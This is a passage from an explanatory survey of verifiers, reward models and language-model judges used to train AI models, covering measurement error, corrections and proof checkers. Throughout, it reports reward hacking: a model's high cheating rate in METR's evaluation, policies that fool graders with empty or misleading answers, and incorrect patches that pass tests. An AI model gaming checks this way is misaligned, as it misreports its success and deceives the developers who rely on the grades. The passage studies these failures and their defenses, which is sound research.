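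Even measuring what a finished model can do has become harder. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. The model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. The estimate depends on how METR scores the cheating:

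| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure but considers none of these figures robust. It also believes the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats. These figures come from an evaluation, but training based only on test results would have rewarded the same attempts as successes.

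### Correcting for known errors

If a developer knows a and b, the formula can be turned around to estimate the true reward:

corrected reward = (observed reward − a) / (1 − a − b)

With a = 0.05 and b = 0.10, an accepted answer gets 1.12 and a rejected one gets −0.06. Over many verdicts, correct answers average 1 and wrong answers average 0. The correction has no effect if training then rescales the rewards within each group, because the rescaling cancels it. Cai and colleagues therefore use the correction in place of the usual rescaling.

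The correction becomes unstable when a + b is close to 1, because it divides by a number near zero. Their second method avoids the division and needs only the false-negative rate. They estimate this rate by having a small language model recheck a sample of the answers that the rules reject. The table compares this method with four alternatives by the policy's average score on six mathematics benchmarks.

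| Policy | Before training | Rules | Language-model judge | Rules with rechecking | Rechecking and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The correction improved on rules by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Rechecking alone did worse than rules for three of the four policies, although a similar design had helped in Huang and colleagues' experiment. The language-model judge did worse than rules for all four and left Llama 3.2 3B with a lower score than before training.

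In the test where errors depended on format, the same correction raised the final score from 17.6% to 31.9%. But Gupta and Joshi report that it failed on references that repeated a model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates, and that nobody has tested it against errors a policy can exploit.

### Making judges and tests harder to exploit

Retraining can remove a known weakness. Zhao and colleagues trained the last grader in the table of empty responses on the 160,000 examples that Su and colleagues had used, plus 20,000 responses with no real content, labelled as wrong. The retrained graders accepted almost none of the empty responses in most tests, and at most about 5% in one of the harder ones. The smaller one still agreed closely with people on ordinary answers (a kappa of 0.90), so it hadn't simply become stricter. The researchers tested it only on fixed sets of responses, not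 as a reward in training.

They also found that chain of thought and majority voting didn't reliably help. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt helped considerably, but a judge needs the question to recognise some wrong answers.

Gupta and Joshi tested retrained judges in training. They reported that retraining cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives. When they searched for new weaknesses, they still found inputs that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Developers would probably have to keep retraining judges as policies improve.

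A judge that gives its verdict directly may be safer than one that writes out its reasoning. Huang and colleagues trained a policy with the 3-billion-parameter xVerify, which outputs only a verdict, and xVerify's rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. They suggest that text in an answer can steer a judge's written reasoning towards the wrong conclusion. This is one experiment with a single policy, but it gives some reason to question whether a judge that only matches answers needs to write an assessment.

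A developer can also use an expensive, accurate grader for only some training steps. When Egashira and colleagues used one at every tenth step, policies that would otherwise have stopped improving reached nearly full accuracy eventually. Preventing a collapse required using it at every second step. In most cases, the policy kept the feature that the faulty grader rewarded and learned to combine it with correct working.

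For code, repairing the tests and the surrounding software is often cheap. Gupta and Joshi cite one project that cut agents' exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering their task success, and another that repaired nine of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60. These repairs fix only the weaknesses already found.

### Policies trained with grounded and text-only judges

Plesner and colleagues made the most direct comparison by replacing the program that runs the tests with a language model judge, which read the code and the tests and predicted which tests would pass. Qwen3-8B scored 0.487 before training. Its best score was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, and 0.900 when the tests were run.

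Training on test results produced the best policy, but training against the larger judge achieved about 93% of the same improvement. Both judges' results come from single runs, so the 2.9-point gap is uncertain. The judges could see the tests, so they had more information than a judge that sees only the problem and the code. Because the final scores also came from running tests, the comparison somewhat favours the policy trained on test results.

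Grounding made a larger difference for factual accuracy. In the experiments by Chen, Asai and colleagues described earlier, training substantially reduced false claims in long answers when the judge could read web pages, but not when it couldn't.

References can help in medicine even when the judge doesn't compare answers with them directly. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, language models wrote marking criteria for medical questions, and a judge used these criteria to score the policy. The policy scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, when the criteria came from reference answers and 32.0 when they didn't.

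More accurate judges don't always train proportionally better policies. Yan and colleagues found that judges with accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse, while judges with at least 92% accuracy improved it. But xVerify, which is much more accurate than the rules in Math-Verify on fixed answers, improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. The kind of question probably explains part of this. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that a strong model-based grader matters most when answers are hard to check, and rules already handle simple numerical answers well.

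Using a text-only judge to decide which policy is better is also risky. In another study from the survey, policies trained with reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge used for evaluation, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. The modest gains from references in open-ended tasks were measured with this kind of evaluation, so they are less certain than the gains in code. For agents that use tools on long tasks, Gupta and Joshi found audits of graders but no studies that trained a policy against those graders.

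## Where does a learned reward model end and a verifier begin?

The word "verifier" first became popular in this field as the name for a trained model. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 models write 100 solutions to each of 7,500 school word problems, and labelled a solution correct if it reached the right final answer. They then trained a second model to predict the probability that a solution was correct. For each new problem, the system sampled 100 solutions and kept the one with the highest predicted probability. This helped about as much as making the model that wrote the solutions 30 times larger.

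Cobbe and colleagues' verifier was a scalar reward model trained on correctness instead of preferences, and it had a reward model's weaknesses. With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy rose until the system sampled about 400 solutions per problem, then fell. They suggest that a larger search finds more wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. A small verifier also worked well with a large model generating the solutions, so they suspected that it relied on fairly coarse cues.

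Three years later, *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for almost the opposite idea, in which a deterministic function replaces the reward model.

Both meanings of "verifier" are still in use. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) lists four verifiers: exact match, Math-Verify, running code on tests, and a prompted Llama 3.1 8B.

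*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines the word by results instead of mechanism. A reward model r is a verifier with margin δ if, for every question x, every correct answer y⁺ and every incorrect answer y⁻:

r(x, y⁺) ≥ r(x, y⁻) + δ, where δ > 0

A learned model could meet this definition if it never made a mistake, but nobody can test one on every possible answer, so in practice the definition describes a goal. A program fails to meet it if it rejects 1/2 because the reference is 0.5, since it then gives a correct answer the same score as a wrong one.

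### Three questions about any check

Instead of drawing a single line between reward models and verifiers, a developer can ask:

1. Which steps of the verdict does a model carry out?
2. What stays fixed outside the model?
3. Does acceptance guarantee that the answer is correct relative to a stated specification?

The specification is the definition of "correct" that the check uses, such as a formal statement, a reference answer or a set of tests. A check that offers the guarantee is called sound, meaning it has no false positives relative to the specification. A complete check has no false negatives.

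*Trust but Verify* (2026), in which one language model questions another about its answer, takes these terms from the theory of interactive proofs. It claims only that its language models' verdicts may separate reliable answers from unreliable ones in practice, without a formal guarantee. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the verdicts were close to chance.

The table applies the three questions to seven kinds of check. It assumes that the fixed programs have no bugs and that the policy can't alter them.

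| Check | Who wrote the specification | Learned steps | Fixed outside the model | What acceptance guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Whoever wrote the formal statement | None | Statement and logical rules | The proof establishes the formal statement |
| Exact match | Author of the reference | None | Reference and comparison rule | The extracted answer is identical to the reference |
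| Human-written tests | Author of the tests | None | Tests and interpreter | The program passes these tests |
| Model-written tests | A model, from the task | Writing the tests | Interpreter | The program passes these tests, which may be wrong |
| Learned answer matching | Author of the reference | Comparing the answer with the reference | Reference | Nothing |
| Tool-calling judge | The judge, from its prompt | Choosing the check, reading the result, giving the verdict | Tool | Nothing |
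| Text-only judge | The judge, from its prompt | All of them | Nothing | Nothing |

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for scientific research, also ranks checks in tiers. It places learned verifiers below executable ones because a learned verifier's soundness is "empirical rather than guaranteed".

A method in a higher row isn't necessarily more accurate. Math-Verify has no learned steps, but it did much worse than Qwen3-32B on VerifyBench. Soundness limits false positives, but most of rules' mistakes are false negatives.

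A check can also be fully deterministic and measure the wrong thing. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses a task in which each answer contains a decision and the reasons for it. An exact program computes the true reward, and the researchers degrade one stage of that program at a time. A version that checks only the decision has no learned steps, but it picked the better of two answers no more often than a coin flip would. Versions that leave out one of the task's rules picked the worse answer only 2% or 4% of the time, depending on the rule.

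### Proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean is the closest thing to a perfect verifier. A person or a model writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the earlier ones by fixed logical rules. Confident comments in the proof don't affect the result. If the kernel has no bugs, every proof it accepts proves the formal statement.

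However, the formal statement may not express what its author meant. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that 7 is the only multiple of 7 between 1 and 10. A translator swaps the limits and writes, "If n is a multiple of 7, greater than 10 and less than 1, then n = 7." No such number exists, so the statement is trivially true, and it would still be true if it ended with "n = 8". The kernel would correctly accept a short proof of this statement, but that proof would not solve the original problem.

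Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that reported 4,833 problems in five benchmarks of formal proofs. These included trivially true statements, statements that nobody could prove, and loopholes in the surrounding software. The auditors mechanically proved only 398 of these findings, so the total may be too high.

They also cite a system that automatically translates answers into formal statements before trying to prove them. Its precision was 84.5%, so about 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong. The errors presumably came from the translation rather than the kernel. For a fixed set of problems, people can reduce this risk by reviewing each formal statement once and reusing it for every attempt.

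### Adding checks to a preference score

*Agentic Reward Modeling* combines a scalar reward model with checks of facts and instructions. Its system, RewardAgent, adds up the scores:

r(x, y) = λ s(x, y) + w₁a₁(x, y) + w₂a₂(x, y)

Here, s is the preference score from ArmoRM, a₁ is the score for factual accuracy, and a₂ is the score for following instructions. The researchers set λ and both weights to 1. The formula leaves out any checker that the router doesn't choose for the instruction.

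Suppose a request has two constraints that a program can check, and each one an answer meets adds 0.5 to its preference score. An answer with a preference score of 0.14 that meets one constraint gets a total of 0.64. Another with a preference score of 0.11 that meets both gets 1.11, so it ranks higher. The checks matter far more than the preference score here, but they would hardly matter if preference scores ranged from 0 to 100.

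The instruction checker runs a model-written script for each constraint, repairing any scripts that crash. Its score is the share of constraints that the answer meets. The fact checker writes questions about the claims where two answers differ, gathers evidence, and then scores both answers.

The table shows how often several systems picked the better of two answers. GPT-4o mini ran every part of RewardAgent except ArmoRM. The researchers who built RewardAgent also built IFBench. In IFBench's hard pairs, the worse answer breaks exactly one constraint.

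| System | RM-Bench chat, hard | JudgeBench, knowledge | IFBench, hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 15.0% | 51.9% | 51.9% | 45.9% |
| ArmoRM | 34.6% | 51.9% | 59.5% | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50.1% | 74.4% | 64.0% | 69.1% |
| RewardAgent | 60.2% | 68.2% | 78.0% | 72.5% |
| RewardAgent with web search | 59.7% | 60.7% | 76.1% | 70.3% |

RewardAgent did far better than either of the models it was built from, but its best version didn't search the web. Its evidence about facts came from GPT-4o mini's own parametric knowledge, so the fact check relied on nothing outside the model. By the three questions, it was a text-only judge with a more careful procedure. When GPT-4o mini scored factual accuracy directly instead of following that procedure, accuracy on the RM-Bench chat pairs fell from 73.1% to 54.0%. The researchers think the version with web search did worse because the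 search results contained irrelevant information.

The instruction checker resembles model-written tests. If the model misreads "at most 100 words" as "at least 100 words", the interpreter will enforce the wrong rule.

A version of RewardAgent built on smaller open models also improved a policy trained on its choices. Zephyr-7B wrote eight answers to each instruction, a reward model picked the best and worst, and Zephyr was then trained on those pairs with DPO. On trivia questions, Zephyr scored 54.8% before this training, 51.6% after training on ArmoRM's choices and 55.3% after training on RewardAgent's. On checkable instructions, its score rose from 43.3% to 52.7% with ArmoRM and 58.2% with RewardAgent.

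### Predicting a test result

*RM-RF* replaces an executed check with a learned one to save time. Its model reads source code, the existing tests and a newly written test, and makes three predictions:

- whether the test compiles and runs successfully;
- whether it makes the tests cover more lines of the code;
- whether it helps them detect more mutants, which are copies of the code with small deliberate faults.

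The training labels came from running the tests, but the trained model doesn't run anything. The best version, based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, had an average F1 of 0.69 on projects it hadn't seen, up from 0.59 before training. On tests written by newer models such as GPT-5, eight of its nine scores across three programming languages were between 0.54 and 0.60.

The researchers also compared the share of tests the model predicted would be useful with the share that execution showed to be useful. GPT-5's overall prediction of 33% was close to the actual 36%, but only because large errors in individual languages cancelled out. It predicted 41% for Go, where execution found 67%, and 27% for Java, where execution found 7%. Its predictions would therefore be a poor basis for deciding which language needs better tests.

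The model is still faster than execution. A larger version evaluated all the examples in under three hours, while building and running them took several days. A developer could use such a model to discard weak tests and then run the rest. The researchers haven't tried it as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a policy could learn to write tests that only look useful.

### LLM-as-a-Verifier

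In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) use "verifier" for a language model that scores agents' work without further training. They define a judge as someone who forms an overall opinion, and a verifier as someone who confirms that something is correct, which requires a more detailed evaluation. Their distinction doesn't depend on whether anything runs outside the model.

Most judges output a single score, such as 5 out of 5, and discard the probabilities behind it. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4, and another a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4. Both get a 5, so they tie. Kwok and colleagues use the average score that the probabilities imply, which is 4.9 for the first answer and 4.6 for the second:

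score = Σ p(v) × v, summed over every possible score v

They use a 20-point scale, evaluate each answer several times, and average the results over separate criteria. For programming agents, the criteria are whether the work meets the requirements, whether the output has the right form, and whether the logs contain any errors.

In one task, two agents sped up a slow database query, but only one confirmed on the real database that the output hadn't changed. An ordinary judge with a five-point scale tied the two in 88 of 100 evaluations. When the judge used probabilities on the same scale, it ranked the correct agent higher 69 times, and a 20-point scale raised this to 77.

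To choose among many attempts, the system first compares each one with two others. It then picks the few that did best and compares the rest only with those. If it picks three out of 20 attempts, this takes at most 74 comparisons, instead of the 190 needed to compare every pair.

The table shows how often the chosen attempt solved the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash did the scoring.

| Benchmark | Average attempt | Chosen attempt | Perfect choice |
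|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 (5 attempts) | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (3 attempts) | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

The system captured 38% of the possible gain on Terminal-Bench and 25% on SWE-bench. Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so the gain there is about three more tasks. On pairs of robot videos, the method picked the video showing more progress 87.4% of the time, compared with 70.8% when the same model gave ordinary scores.

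Kwok and colleagues also added the score to the usual reward for mathematics, which checks the final answer, and Qwen3-8B reached the same accuracy in about 10% fewer training steps. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the policy trained on the score alone.

By the three questions, this is a text-only judge in the programming tests. The agent's record often contains program output, which is good evidence, but the score depends on how the model interprets it. Finer scores and repeated evaluations reduce ties and random variation. However, if the judge consistently misreads a log, averaging eight evaluations won't correct the bias, a limitation Kwok and colleagues acknowledge.

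### Do executed checks differ in kind?

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the main advantage of a deterministic verifier is that it has no reward-model error, except when an answer passes the check without being correct. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book about reinforcement learning, describes a learned reward model as an approximation with holes that a policy can find. It adds that a developer can work out what a fixed program rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, Srivastava and Aggarwal make the stronger claim that a policy can't trick a compiler or a proof checker.

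The best argument for this view is that wording can't affect an executed result. If a program returns 7 and the test expects 8, the test fails regardless of what is written in the program's comments, but those comments may mislead a judge that reads them. A language model can also be consistent, so consistency isn't the important difference. The Llama judge in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* always picks its most likely output, so it gives almost the same verdict every time. If a misleading phrase in an answer causes a wrong verdict once, the same answer will probably cause it again.

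A policy can still exploit a program without persuading anyone. One mathematics checker in Gupta and Joshi's survey accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more. In another study, an attacker who could keep revising patches found an incorrect one that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks.

These examples count against the claim that programs can't be tricked, but not against the whole position. A developer can find and fix the off-by-one error in the checker's code, while a weakness in a language model is spread across billions of weights, and retraining may leave other weaknesses in place.

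### Or is the difference one of degree?

Almost every check depends on a human or model decision at some point. Someone has to choose the tests, write the reference or translate the theorem. A tool-calling judge also has to interpret the tool's output, and misreading it was a major source of DeepSeek-V3.2's errors on AJ-Bench. On this view, running a program makes part of the verdict more reliable, but the reliability of the whole verdict is still limited by its least reliable step.

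Gupta and Joshi's conclusions support much of this argument, though they don't present it as a theory of what a verifier is. They find that whether a check wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects depends on what it tests and who built it, not on whether it is a program or a model. For example, when language models wrote tests to close loopholes in existing ones, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the known correct patch, even though an interpreter ran them.

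It matters when the model gets involved. If it writes tests from the task alone, the policy's answer can't influence them, and a person can review them before training starts. A model that reads each answer before giving a verdict can be misled by any of them. RewardAgent and TIR-Judge both combine a model with executed code, but RewardAgent's instruction scripts are closer to the first, safer arrangement. TIR-Judge reads the answer first, and its verdict doesn't have to follow the interpreter's output.

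### Accuracy under optimisation

A third position classifies a check by how it performs when a policy or a search is optimised against it, regardless of how the check works. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) define a verifier as a check that is sound, requires few resources and is robust under optimisation. They call a check robust if a model trained against it can't systematically earn rewards for false claims. They argue that only proof checkers, program execution and the rules of games currently qualify.

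Best-of-N selection provides a simple test, because a larger N puts more pressure on the judge. If the judge's scores and the answers' true quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, then:

average gain with the judge = ρ × average gain with a perfect check

At ρ = 0.5, the judge achieves half the gain of a perfect check at every N. When N is large, the judge needs about N^(1/ρ²) answers to match a perfect check that chooses among N. For N = 16, the formula gives 65,536 answers, but it can overstate the number by as much as a factor of 24 when N is this small.

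Real judges don't follow this model closely. One had a correlation of only about 0.12 but still achieved 74% of a perfect check's result at N = 32, because it was good at identifying the best answers. So average agreement can be a poor guide to how well a judge selects answers.

Reddy M and Karmakar also ran an experiment with tiny programs made of four operations, such as adding 1 or doubling. A program's true quality was the share of eight examples it got right. A simple learned model scored programs from counts of their operations and pairs of operations, while the sound check ran them. The table shows the quality of the program the learned model chose as a share of the quality of the one the sound check chose.

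| Programs to choose from | 1 | 16 | 128 | 512 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model's relative quality | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

With 2,048 programs to choose from, the sound check's choices got 83% of the examples right and the learned model's got 10%. The sound check was guaranteed to do at least as well, because the learned model was deliberately crude and execution also defined true quality. In a larger set of possible programs, the learned model's results levelled off instead of collapsing.

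The tests with real language models are more informative. On short Python problems, a weak judge did worse relative to execution as N grew, while a stronger judge held up significantly better. A language model prompted to write misleading answers did not raise the judge's scores. But choosing the highest-scoring of several honest attempts could still leave a large gap between the judge's score and the true result, because with enough attempts some wrong answers happen to look right. This weakens the argument that a check is safe because it resists persuasion, since weak tests have the same problem.

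The main objection to judging checks by performance is that a good result only shows that a check works under the pressure applied so far. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without references that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. They also cite a theoretical result that low-compute tests can't predict how accurate heavy selection will be.

Measuring true quality also requires a trusted standard, which is often missing for essays or advice. If a program can supply that standard, developers can use it to correct the learned model as well as to test it. When Reddy M and Karmakar trained a policy against a fixed reward model, the policy's reward from executed tests fell by 90% even as the reward model's scores rose. When they instead kept retraining the reward model on test results for 10% of the answers, the policy's final reward from executed tests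 was six times as high.
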